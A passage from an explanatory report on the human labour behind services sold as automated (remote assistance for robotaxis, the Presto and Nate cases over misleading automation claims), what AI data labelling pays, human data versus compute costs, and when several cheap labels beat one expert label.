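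Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. According to Markey's office, they can take control of a car and drive it at up to ten miles an hour. Tesla said in its reply that they can take over only when the car is stationary. Koopman (2026), a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, writes in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers. This stretches the word "driver" in Waymo's case, since its assistants don't operate the wheel or brakes. Koopman is more persuasive when he argues that the real question is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together.

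### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation, a Californian company, developed Presto Voice to take orders at drive-throughs. Between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) that this was false.

In the first version built on Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text. A person in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software spoke the confirmation. The system could not process any order without this person. In June 2023 Presto began to test a more advanced version at a few restaurants. It could complete some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of orders.

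Presto nevertheless reported a "non-intervention" rate of more than 95%. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If agents abroad typed in all of 100 orders and restaurant staff helped with four, Presto's method would give a rate of 96%, even though the machine took no orders by itself. Presto later disclosed that, even by its own method, the average across all restaurants using its technology was 85%.

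Some of the company's executives saw the problem. In January 2023 one of them worried that it was advertising more than 95% accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". A year earlier, another had written that accuracy was "not a major concern" with humans in the loop. The human workers made an immature product accurate enough to sell, which also made it hard for outsiders to see how immature it was.

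Part of the case concerned who made the speech technology, not hidden workers. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on another company's speech technology, which Presto described as its own. Presto's largest customer continued to use that technology afterwards.

The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but did not fine it, after considering its finances, cooperation and the corrections it had made. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. By then it was no longer listed on Nasdaq, and a group of investors had bought its assets. Presto (2025) announced that the business continues as a private company, Presto Phoenix.

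Presto has also offered a version called Pure AI, which, according to Verdict Foodservice, works without off-site people and hands orders it cannot process to restaurant staff. Presto's old "non-intervention" rate might look worse for this product, even though the share of orders that no human touches would have risen, because failures that agents abroad used to catch now reach the restaurant. The change also moves the remaining work from agents in low-wage countries to American restaurant employees, which gives the restaurants a stronger reason to want fewer failures.

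### Nate's shopping app

The case against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, goes further because prosecutors allege deliberate deception. Nate offered to complete purchases on any shopping website. When a user tapped one button, the app was supposed to use AI to select the item's size, enter the address and pay. Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The SEC sued Saniger at the same time. Both the prosecutors' and the SEC's claims are allegations, not court findings.

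According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to step in. Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, "if you look at the automation piece only", and exceeded 99% on the sites that mattered most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time. In June 2021 an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

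According to the complaint, engineers also stood by during demonstrations to complete test purchases by hand, and they had a list of important investors' email addresses so that workers could process those orders promptly. An investor who tried the app would have seen a successful purchase but not whether a person had made it. Prosecutors add that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard of automation figures and told employees to keep the rate secret.

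In late 2021 Nate began to complete a significant share of orders with bots, which follow fixed steps on websites that engineers have prepared them for. These orders were automated, but the bots were far simpler than the AI Saniger had described. He had told investors that such bots crash whenever a shop changes its design, so those who had paid for a system that could handle any website had reason to care about the difference.

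Nate closed in January 2023, after a news article questioned its technology and another funding round failed. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, according to *The First Real Test* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. As of June 2026, both cases were at an early stage, and the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November. The firm considers this the first case about claims of AI to head for trial instead of a settlement.

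*Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, from another law firm, White & Case, contrasts the charges with an SEC settlement on similar facts a few months earlier, which involved negligence and no fine. That description fits the SEC's settlement with Presto. The allegations about what Saniger knew and hid probably explain much of the difference. According to the SEC, Saniger had also sold $3 million of Nate shares to an investor.

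### What "automated" can mean

A company that calls its service automated may mean that no person takes part in a transaction, or only that people handle the exceptions. It may also mean that nobody labelled data to train the system or that nobody has to maintain it, though few companies say either outright. These claims are independent. A navigation app can plan a route with no person involved while staff editors keep repairing the map. TomTom's explanation for its 2022 job cuts was about map maintenance, not route planning.

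The cases fare quite differently against the four claims:

| Service | No person in the transaction | People only in exceptions | No people in training | No people in upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Walk Out | False for some visits | Disputed for 2022, unclear since | False | False |
| Waymo | False for some rides | Plausible, but rate secret | Almost certainly false | False |
| Presto Voice, first version | False for every order | False | Unknown | Unknown |
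| Presto Voice, 2023 test | False for about 70% of orders | False | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nate, until mid-2021 | False for nearly every order, the SEC alleges | False, the SEC alleges | Unknown | Unknown |

There is no agreed standard for how rare exceptions must be. Amazon's engineers reportedly aimed for 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales in one such system. By comparison, a service in which people enter 70% of orders relies on them for its routine work, and the machine handles only a minority of orders.

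Amazon's rebuttal shows how easily labelling data can be confused with checking receipts. The company answered a question about who produces Just Walk Out receipts partly by explaining that nearly all AI systems need people to label data. That is true, and labelling alone doesn't make Just Walk Out a fraud, but it doesn't establish how many receipts a person checked.

Builder.ai sold AI-assisted app development. The widely repeated story that its engineers posed as AI is disputed. A firm that builds apps would be expected to employ engineers, so their presence is weak evidence of deception. Showing a deception like the one alleged at Nate would require records of engineers doing a task that the company had told customers or investors its software did alone.

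To support the claim that no person takes part, a company would have to publish the share of transactions handled without any work by its own staff or by vendors' workers abroad. To support the claim that people step in only for exceptions, it would also have to publish the error rate, the typical length of an intervention and a description of what people do in one. It should give the date and product version for both kinds of figures, since Presto had two versions in use with very different rates. It would also help to know how the rate varies between sites, because an average can hide large differences.

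For training and upkeep, the useful figures are the hours people spend on labelling and maintenance, and how those hours change as the service grows. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold all of this. Waymo disclosed how many assistants it has on duty and where they work, and competitors can probably learn more about its costs from that than they could from an intervention rate.

### Whether the work will remain

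Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studied small paid tasks in France with Tubaro and Coville, argues that AI development will always need people to do data work. In *The myth of automation*, an interview with Arets, he says this is because developers must keep training their systems, adapting them to customers and checking them for errors. According to the article's subtitle, this labour will be cheap.

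Part of Casilli's evidence is that earlier forecasts of automation failed. Researchers predicted that robots would replace almost half of all jobs, but global unemployment did not rise, and employees whose tasks disappeared often got new tasks. This is a good reason to distrust such forecasts, but it is little help in predicting whether people will still be entering drive-through orders in ten years, because order takers who find work elsewhere have still left the service.

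Intervention rates have fallen in some services. The best evidence comes from Presto, because the SEC examined it. Presto's first version needed a person for every order. The next needed one for about 70% of orders, but Presto tested it at only a few restaurants. The SEC's complaint against Saniger describes a similar shift at Nate after it introduced bots. Waymo reports a large fall in requests per mile but gives no numbers, and Amazon's figures from 2022 and 2024 may not measure the same thing. The evidence is thin, but it shows that the share of work done by people can fall, though not that it settles at zero.

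The workforce can also grow while the rate of interventions falls. The total time people spend on interventions is the number of transactions multiplied by the rate and by the minutes per case. If Waymo cut its requests per ride to a fifth and gave ten times as many rides, its assistants would have twice as much work. The company told Markey only that requests grow more slowly than mileage, so the number of requests could still rise every year. Casilli's claim about the number of workers and Waymo's claim about its cars could therefore both be true.

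Interventions are also only part of the work Casilli has in mind. A company may reduce them by paying for more labels, which moves the labour from the live service to the training data. Testing Casilli's forecast properly would require knowing how many hours of labelling each improvement took, which the companies have not published.

The prediction that the labour will stay cheap is harder to defend. Markey's office found that six of the seven vehicle companies have no remote assistants abroad, and Waymo reserves its most complex cases for staff in the United States. Low wages also save less as people handle a smaller share of transactions. If 70% of transactions each need two minutes of a person's time, paying $6 an hour instead of $30 saves an average of 56 cents per transaction. If only 5% do, it saves 4 cents, and a company may well prefer to spend that on someone who makes fewer mistakes.

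## What labelling work costs, from crowd workers to specialists

Hourly figures for labelling AI data can range from less than $2 in take-home pay to $400 in a job listing. Some of that gap comes from comparing different measures, since the same hour of labelling can have four quite different rates. The offered rate is the hourly amount stated in a listing or research budget. The client's price includes whatever the vendor keeps. Take-home pay is what the worker receives after tax. Effective pay is the worker's earnings divided by all the hours the work took, including unpaid time spent looking for tasks or on broken tasks they abandoned.

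### Two dollars an hour on Mechanical Turk

The most detailed evidence on effective pay is about ten years old. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) studied 2,676 workers who had installed a browser extension that logged their tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. For each of 3.8 million tasks, the extension recorded the reward and when the worker accepted and finished the task. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, or about $2 after an adjustment for workers who accept several tasks at once and do them in turn. Only 4% averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

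Requesters, the customers who post tasks, paid an average of $11.58 per hour of completed work. This is higher than the workers' $2 because the average counts each requester equally, whether they posted one task or 405,709, and low-paying requesters posted much more of the work. The median requester paid $4.57.

Unpaid time lowered pay further. Workers spent 45,778 of their 143,981 recorded hours on tasks they abandoned, for which they received nothing. They earned about $96 each over the whole period, or roughly $256,000 together. That is $2.60 for each hour spent on submitted tasks, or $1.80 with the abandoned ones included. Abandoned tasks therefore cut hourly pay by about a third, but it would have been very low even without them. The gaps between tasks added less than 5% to working time, and requesters rejected under 1% of the tasks whose outcome the extension captured.

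Even the loss of a third may be an overestimate. Half of the abandoned tasks lasted under 30 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so a few very long tasks account for most of the lost hours. Some of the workers on those tasks had probably left a browser tab open.

Pay also varied a lot between tasks that need no professional training. Median pay was $1.24 an hour for transcribing data and $10.30 for evaluating videos.

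The extension's users had chosen to install a tool that shows the hourly pay of tasks, so they may have been better than most workers at avoiding badly paid ones. The log did not include their countries, so the American minimum wage is only a rough benchmark. The figures are also poor evidence of what crowd workers earn in 2026, because they describe Mechanical Turk up to the start of 2017.

### What OpenAI paid and what Kenyan workers received

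The client's price and the worker's pay for the same job are rarely both public. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four workers to report both. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, an outsourcing firm that employs labellers in Kenya. About three dozen people labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text.

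OpenAI agreed to pay $12.50 an hour. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. After tax they took home at least $1.32 an hour. Senior labellers, who checked other people's work, could reach $2 an hour. OpenAI's rate was six to nine times what the workers took home.

Sama told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. In another statement, quoted by BigDATAwire, the company said monthly pay was $210 to $323. Working 180 hours a month at $3.74 would have paid about $670, so probably a few senior people at most earned the top rate.

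Sama also said that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. This is a reasonable objection to treating the whole difference as profit, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it was profit without Sama's accounts.

The cost of each label is uncertain too. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. If OpenAI paid for every hour of the shift, each passage cost it 45 to 75 cents using the employees' figures, or $1.61 using Sama's. Sama ended the work eight months early, and OpenAI never paid the full $200,000.

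A research project from the same period shows a similar gap on a small scale. *DOC* (2022), which compared two systems that write long stories, used annotators hired through the vendor Surge AI. In the main experiment, workers received $1.20 per comparison. The target was about $20 an hour, which assumes 3.6 minutes per comparison. A worker who took six minutes would have earned $12 an hour. In another experiment, Surge AI designed and ran the task itself for $1,000. Twenty workers were expected to spend 30 to 45 minutes each, so the client paid $67 to $100 per hour of labelling. At $20 an hour, the workers would have received $200 to $300 of the $1,000, though the paper does not give their actual pay.

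### Listings in 2026

By October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train AI models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by PYMNTS. Experts in condensed matter physics could get $170 and software engineers up to $120. In July, InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) described a Mercor listing that offered experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds a portfolio and plans retirement withdrawals.

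Advertised pay for specialist work varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, uses the public job pages of platforms that hire for this work. Among roles open to US residents between 7 November and 4 December 2026, the median rate for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

That category covers jobs as different as surgeon and bookkeeper, but the gaps between platforms remain in narrower fields. Across roles in all countries, the platforms' medians ranged from $20 to $141 for law, from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, and from $18 to $180 for finance and accounting.

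These figures are offers, which don't indicate how many hours of work will follow. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya, an unemployed content marketer who saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. It led her to Mercor, where an AI eventually interviewed her. Weeks later she was offered work, subject to a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions, model answers and grading criteria for a client whose name she never learned. The project stopped after her second day, and a few days later a supervisor said it was cancelled. Katya thought the pay was good and had been counting on it for the deposit on a flat.

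Judging by Mercor's own figures, many people on its platform probably earn far less than a full-time income at the advertised rates. Contractors received two-thirds of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $16 million a week. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so the average is roughly $525 per person, which is less than six hours' work at $90 an hour. The payment and headcount figures may not cover exactly the same months, and individual earnings vary widely. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who reportedly made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

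### What researchers pay experts

Academic projects hire experts for much less. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models advise people on Chinese civil cases. Two people with master's degrees in law checked its data at $15 an hour. Their 98 hours of work cost $1,470, less than four hours at the top rate offered to civil rights lawyers. Sixteen undergraduates, at $7 an hour, read the facts of real cases and then wrote to an imaginary legal assistant from memory. The law students among them included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%, but the hourly rate was the same for both groups. The researchers hired everyone through a vendor, Panshi Data, so the workers may have received less than these sums.

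Annotators described as experts are not always paid more than crowd workers. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI tutors, paid doctoral students with teaching experience $15 an hour. Crowd workers with science or engineering degrees, recruited through the British platform Prolific, got $10. Undergraduates who checked whether the physics, chemistry and mathematics made sense got $5, although their task depended on subject knowledge. The researchers followed Prolific's pay guidelines for the crowd workers and compared the undergraduates' rate with local minimum wages.

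*MRMR* (2025), a test that calls itself "expert-level", paid annotators a base rate of $7 an hour to work on questions in their own academic subjects. The paper describes this rate as competitive with what teaching assistants earned at the annotators' universities.

Student rates in Europe are higher. Student assistants for *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) earned €13.52 an hour, or €15.21 with a bachelor's degree. Four more students each received a fixed €912.60 for an estimated 50 hours, which the researchers calculated as about €18.30 an hour. If the work had taken 60 hours, they would have earned €15.21 an hour, the same as assistants with a bachelor's degree.

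The table keeps the four kinds of rate apart. Amounts are per hour.

| Kind of rate | Year | Workers' location | Work | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered, listing | 2026 | Not stated | Civil rights law | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Offered, listing | 2026 | Not stated | Financial advice | $90–$150 | InvestmentNews |
| Offered, platform medians | 2026 | Open to US residents | Law, medicine and finance | $24–$300 | AITraining.jobs |
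| Offered, research budget | 2026 | Not stated | Checking tutoring data: doctoral students, crowd workers, undergraduates | $15, $10, $5 | Hazra and colleagues |
| Offered, research budget | 2026 | Euro area | Students annotating documents | €13.52–€18.30 | *From Variance to Invariance* |
| Offered, research budget | 2025 | Not stated | Questions in the annotator's own subject | $7 | *MRMR* |
| Offered, research budget | 2022 | Not stated | Comparing stories | About $20 | *DOC* |
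| Client's price | 2026 | China | Legal checks by graduates, writing by undergraduates | $15, $7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Client's price | 2022 | Not stated | Comparing stories, vendor runs the task | $67–$100 | *DOC* |
| Client's price | 2021–22 | Kenya | Labelling violent and sexual text | $12.50 | Perrigo |
| Client's price | 2014–17 | Not recorded | Small online tasks, median requester | $4.57 | Hara and colleagues |
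| Take-home pay | 2021–22 | Kenya | Labelling violent and sexual text | $1.32–$2 (Sama: $1.46–$3.74) | Perrigo |
| Effective pay | 2014–17 | Not recorded | Small online tasks, median worker | About $2 | Hara and colleagues |

The wages of Cognizant's map editors in Bothell, $16 to $28 an hour in 2022, would fall near the student rates.

### Why the rates differ so much

The spread in pay probably depends most on what workers could earn elsewhere. A lawyer with plenty of clients gives up a fee for every hour spent grading a chatbot, so a vendor has to offer close to that fee. Many people who take this work have weaker alternatives. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time employees who do it in their spare time. A lawyer who has just lost a job may accept a much lower rate than a busy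 one with the same qualifications.

Location matters largely because it changes those alternatives. A law graduate in China compares $15 with Chinese salaries, not American ones. On the rate card, including roles outside the United States lowers the lowest median for law, medicine and finance from $24 to $12, while the top stays at $300.

Scarcity can push a labelling rate above what an occupation normally pays. Software engineers often earn more than physicists in ordinary jobs, but far fewer people can judge an answer about condensed matter. An AI developer may need only a few such specialists for a short project, and then even $170 an hour adds little to the total bill. The listings with the highest rates may therefore involve very few people.

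Vetting raises the price only when it is hard to pass or expensive to carry out. On Mechanical Turk, tasks that required a qualification paid a median of $2.63 an hour, compared with $2.45 for tasks open to anyone. The most common qualification was a good approval rate on earlier tasks, which the platform can check automatically. A vendor that interviews doctors and verifies their licences must also pay for interviewing the ones it rejects.

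Training can make a low-paid annotator expensive. Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour and needs 100 paid hours of training. If the annotator then does 1,000 hours of labelling, the training adds $1.50 to the cost of each hour. If the project needs only 100 hours of labelling, the training adds $15 and doubles the hourly cost to $30. A client with a short project may therefore spend less on a professional who costs $28 an hour and can start at once. In the video-captioning project, training was the largest single cost.

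Vendors also keep different shares of what clients pay. Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue, so a client pays about $1.50 for each dollar a contractor receives. By Perrigo's figures, Sama's client paid at least $6 for each dollar of take-home pay. The comparison is a little unfair to Sama, which had to pay for an office, supervisors and employees' taxes, whereas contractors pay their own taxes and usually work from home.

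Overhead also makes up a larger share of the price when wages are low. If supervision and checking cost $6 for every hour of labelling, they quadruple the price of a worker who earns $2 an hour but add only 6% to the price of one who earns $100. So moving work to a low-wage country cuts the client's price by a smaller percentage than it cuts wages, and raising those wages would cost the client fairly little. Doubling the lowest take-home pay at Sama would have added $1.32 an hour before tax, about 11% of OpenAI's price.

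These reasons together may not fully explain the advertised rates. For a typical kind of work open to US residents, the highest-paying platform offers 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one. Some of this gap must exist because the categories mix harder tasks with easier ones. But applicants may also not know what other platforms pay, and a platform can advertise a high rate for work it seldom has.

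### Human data compared with computing

Two estimates from 2025 put the cost of human data for training large models above the cost of computing power. They are often cited together, although only one measures what companies spent. The other estimates a cost that nobody paid.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the text used to train language models, such as books, academic papers, code and social media posts. They studied 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at an assumed low wage of $3.85 an hour, writing the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. For example, if people wrote 1,000 words an hour, a trillion words would take a billion hours and cost $3.85 billion.

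The title includes the word "should" because the paper argues that developers owe this money to the writers. The estimate is a useful and probably conservative measure of how much human effort the models draw on, but it is less convincing as a price. Many of the writers had already earned something from their work, and people wrote most of the text for readers, who also benefit from it. A developer who had to commission every sentence would also use far fewer. Almost none of this sum is for annotation, so it doesn't indicate what companies spend on labels.

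Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, added up the estimated 2024 revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared this with the total computing cost of the final training runs for six leading models of that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

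This result depends heavily on counting only the final training runs. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and data centres, which Zhu and Kang acknowledge leaving out. If these came to just over twice the cost of the final runs, computing would be the larger expense. The labelling companies' revenue may include work for customers who don't build language models, which would make the ratio too high, but the estimate also omits annotators whom developers employ directly, which would make it too low. The finding suggests that human data had become a major cost, but doesn't show that it exceeded a developer's whole computing bill.

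Zhu and Kang's growth figure is less reliable. They report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. If these companies' combined revenue had grown that much, their 2023 revenue would have been only about 1% of their 2024 revenue, which is implausible for an established firm like Scale AI. The figure is probably an average distorted by Mercor's very fast early growth. Zhu and Kang say that it is largely due to Mercor and that they don't expect such growth to continue.

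Zhu and Kang also compared computing and labelling costs for two models whose makers had published the amount of data used. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 each, human-made examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 annotations, and they valued the annotations at $60,000.

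The $100 is a guess, but human examples would cost more than the computing at any price above $3.57 each for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents each for SkyRL-SQL. The main weakness in this comparison is that people may not have made the examples. A developer can have another model generate them, and Zhu and Kang allow for this with MiniMax-M1.

There does not seem to be a like-for-like update for 2025 or 2026, as the newer figures cover only parts of the comparison. Scale AI expected revenue of $2 billion in 2025, up from about $870 million the year before. In the first half of 2026, Mercor alone was taking in money from model developers at a rate of more than $1 billion a year. Investors seem to expect revenue to grow further. Nieva (2026), in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*, reported in July that Mercor was seeking $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion,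 twice the previous year's. It raised $750 million, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

An update would also have to separate spending on human data from spending on computing. Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries. Part of what a developer pays a data vendor therefore goes to computing, which Zhu and Kang's method would count as human data.

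*A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, makes the boldest forecast, that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. It argues that free text on the internet is running out, so developers will have to license private data or pay experts to create new data, and will end up investing about as much in data as in computing. A total of $100 billion would be about 80 times Mercor's 2026 revenue, but it includes licences for existing private data, so only part of the money would go to people who label or write anything new.

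## When several cheap labels can replace one expert label

A client who cannot afford an expert for every item can buy several cheap labels for each one and use the majority answer. This practice, called redundancy, can produce better labels than an expert's for less money, but it fails when workers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a map company has photographs of street signs and wants to know whether a delivery van may enter each street. A road sign expert charges $1.00 per photograph and is right 95% of the time. A crowd worker charges $0.10 and is right 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the real price gap can be much larger than tenfold.

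### How accurate a majority is

We assume for now that the workers' mistakes are independent, so one worker's error does not make another's more likely. The chance that all three workers are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, which adds 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

For any odd number of workers *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of

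C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Here *k* is the number of workers who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) counts the ways to choose them. With five workers the answer is 94.2%, and with seven it is 96.7%. Seven crowd workers therefore beat the expert for $0.70.

The result depends heavily on how good each worker is:

| Worker's accuracy | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes | Votes needed to match the expert |
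|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 7 ($0.70) |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% | About 15 ($1.50) |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% | About 65 ($6.50) |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | No number suffices |

At these prices, workers have to be right about 75% of the time for voting to be worthwhile. A majority vote of nine such workers is right 95.1% of the time and costs $0.90. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) used the same formula and pointed out that when workers are right less than half the time, each additional worker makes the majority less accurate. *BUOCA* (Sameki, Lai and colleagues, 2019) proved that above 50%, additional votes bring diminishing returns. With workers who are right 80% of the time, going from one vote to three adds 9.6 percentage points of accuracy, but going from five to seven adds only 2.5.

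### Adding the cost of mistakes

A cheap label can be expensive if it sends a van down the wrong street. The total cost per photograph is

price of the labels + error rate × loss per error.

| Option | Price | Error rate | Total at a $5 loss | Total at a $50 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap label | $0.10 | 20% | $1.10 | $10.10 |
| Seven cheap labels | $0.70 | 3.3% | $0.87 | $2.37 |
| One expert | $1.00 | 5% | $1.25 | $3.50 |

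Seven cheap labels together cost less than one expert label and are more accurate, so they are the better choice however much an error costs. The best number of cheap labels depends on the cost of an error. If an error costs less than about $2, one label is best. At $5, the company should stop at five labels, because the sixth and seventh would cost $0.20 and prevent only $0.12 of damage on average. At $50, it should buy thirteen.

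How many labels a company buys also depends on whose losses it counts. A wrong turn wastes the driver's time and fuel, but the company may lose nothing unless the driver complains or switches to another app. A company that counts only its own losses will buy fewer labels than its users would want.

### Mistakes that every worker makes

In Germany, a no-vehicles sign may have a small plate below it that reads *Anlieger frei*, which exempts people with business in the street, including delivery drivers. A crowd worker who can't read German will probably answer that a delivery van may not enter, and six more such workers will probably give the same answer. This is a shared error, a mistake that many annotators make on the same item, and collecting more votes does not remove it.

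Suppose 10% of the photographs mislead every crowd worker but not the expert, while on the rest the workers are right 80% of the time as before. Seven votes are then right on 96.7% of the ordinary photographs, or 87.0% of all photographs. Even a thousand votes could not raise that share above 90%. At a $50 loss per error, seven cheap labels now cost $7.20 in total, compared with $3.50 for the expert. The expert is also slightly cheaper at a $5 loss, with a total of $1.25 compared with $1.35.

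In this example each worker's overall accuracy has fallen to 72%, which the company might notice. But if the workers were right 88.9% of the time on ordinary photographs, their overall accuracy would stay at 80%, and a vote of seven workers would be right 89.6% of the time rather than 96.7%. The company therefore can't predict how well a vote will work from the workers' average accuracy alone.

A company can't rely on agreement among the workers to reveal the problem either, because unanimous labels are less reliable than disputed ones in the first version of the example. All seven workers agree on 29% of the photographs, and more than a third of those answers are wrong. When at least one worker dissents, the majority is right 96% of the time, because nobody dissents on the misleading photographs.

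In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter make the same objection to the common practice of measuring a dataset's quality by agreement, writing that in such measures "two wrongs make a right". They mention a collection of texts in which annotators marking names tended to miss the same difficult ones. The remedy is to have an expert check a random sample that includes unanimous answers. In the example, ten unanimous answers would contain three or four mistakes on average, so $10 would probably be enough to expose the problem.

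*Anlieger frei* is an example of a gap in knowledge, but annotators can also share a bias. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which the share of positive cases biased annotators in similar ways. Groups mostly made fewer errors than individuals. But in the two most extreme conditions, the typical annotator was wrong more often than right, and the error rate rose as the researchers added more judgments.

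Researchers often express shared error as an effective number of votes,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between two workers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the workers always err together. In the first version of the example *r* is about 0.29, so seven votes are worth only 2.6. However many workers the company hires, they can never be worth more than 1/*r*, or 3.5 votes, a limit that *Odds Law* (2026) derives. The formula measures how steady the share of votes is, not how often the majority is right, so it can't replace a check against expert labels.

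AI models seem to share even more errors than people do, so polling several models instead of people is unlikely to avoid the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the best single model did about as well as the majority. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. On this and two similar datasets, human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

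The correct answers in that study were the majority votes of 100 people, and Kohli drew a third of the items from those people had disagreed on most. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. Models also fail together on exam questions, where this objection applies less because there is an official answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

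The example overstates the expert's advantage in one respect, since items that mislead crowds are often hard for experts too. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023) reported expert agreement of 89% on clips that the crowd had labelled correctly but only 60% on those it had got wrong. If a photograph is older than the sign, the expert will also be wrong, and the company will need a new photograph.

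### Sending disagreements to the expert

When two workers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. A client can therefore buy two cheap labels and pay the expert only when they differ. With independent 80% workers, there are three possible outcomes:

| Two cheap labels | How often | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | Right |
| Both wrong | 4% | Wrong |
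| Different | 32% | The expert's, right 95% of the time |

The average price is $0.20 + 0.32 × $1.00, or $0.52, and the accuracy is 64% + 0.32 × 95%, or 94.4%. This is almost as accurate as the expert for about half the price. A three-way vote between the two workers and the expert would have exactly the same accuracy, because the expert's vote can change the result only when the workers disagree. It would cost $1.20, though, because the client would pay for the expert every time.

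The same approach works without an expert. If the company asks a third crowd worker only when the first two disagree, it gets the same 89.6% accuracy as always taking three votes, but pays $0.23 instead of $0.30. Sameki and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for future work, which would start with two labels and collect more if they conflict.

Referral isn't much better than voting when workers are fairly good, since five cheap votes reach 94.2% accuracy for $0.50. Referral helps much more when workers are weak. If they are right 60% of the time, it reaches 81.6% for $0.68, while seven votes reach only 71.0% for $0.70. A more cautious client could buy three labels and refer any item on which they disagree. With workers who are right 80% of the time, this reaches 96.8% for $0.78, which is both more accurate and cheaper than the expert.

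These figures assume that the expert is as accurate on disputed photographs as on others. If the expert is right on only 80% of them, two labels with referral are no more accurate than three crowd votes. Referral also doesn't catch errors that all the workers make. If 10% of photographs mislead every worker, the workers agree on all of them, none reaches the expert, and accuracy falls to 85.0%, so the company needs the expert to check a random sample of the agreed answers too.

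### Estimating who is reliable

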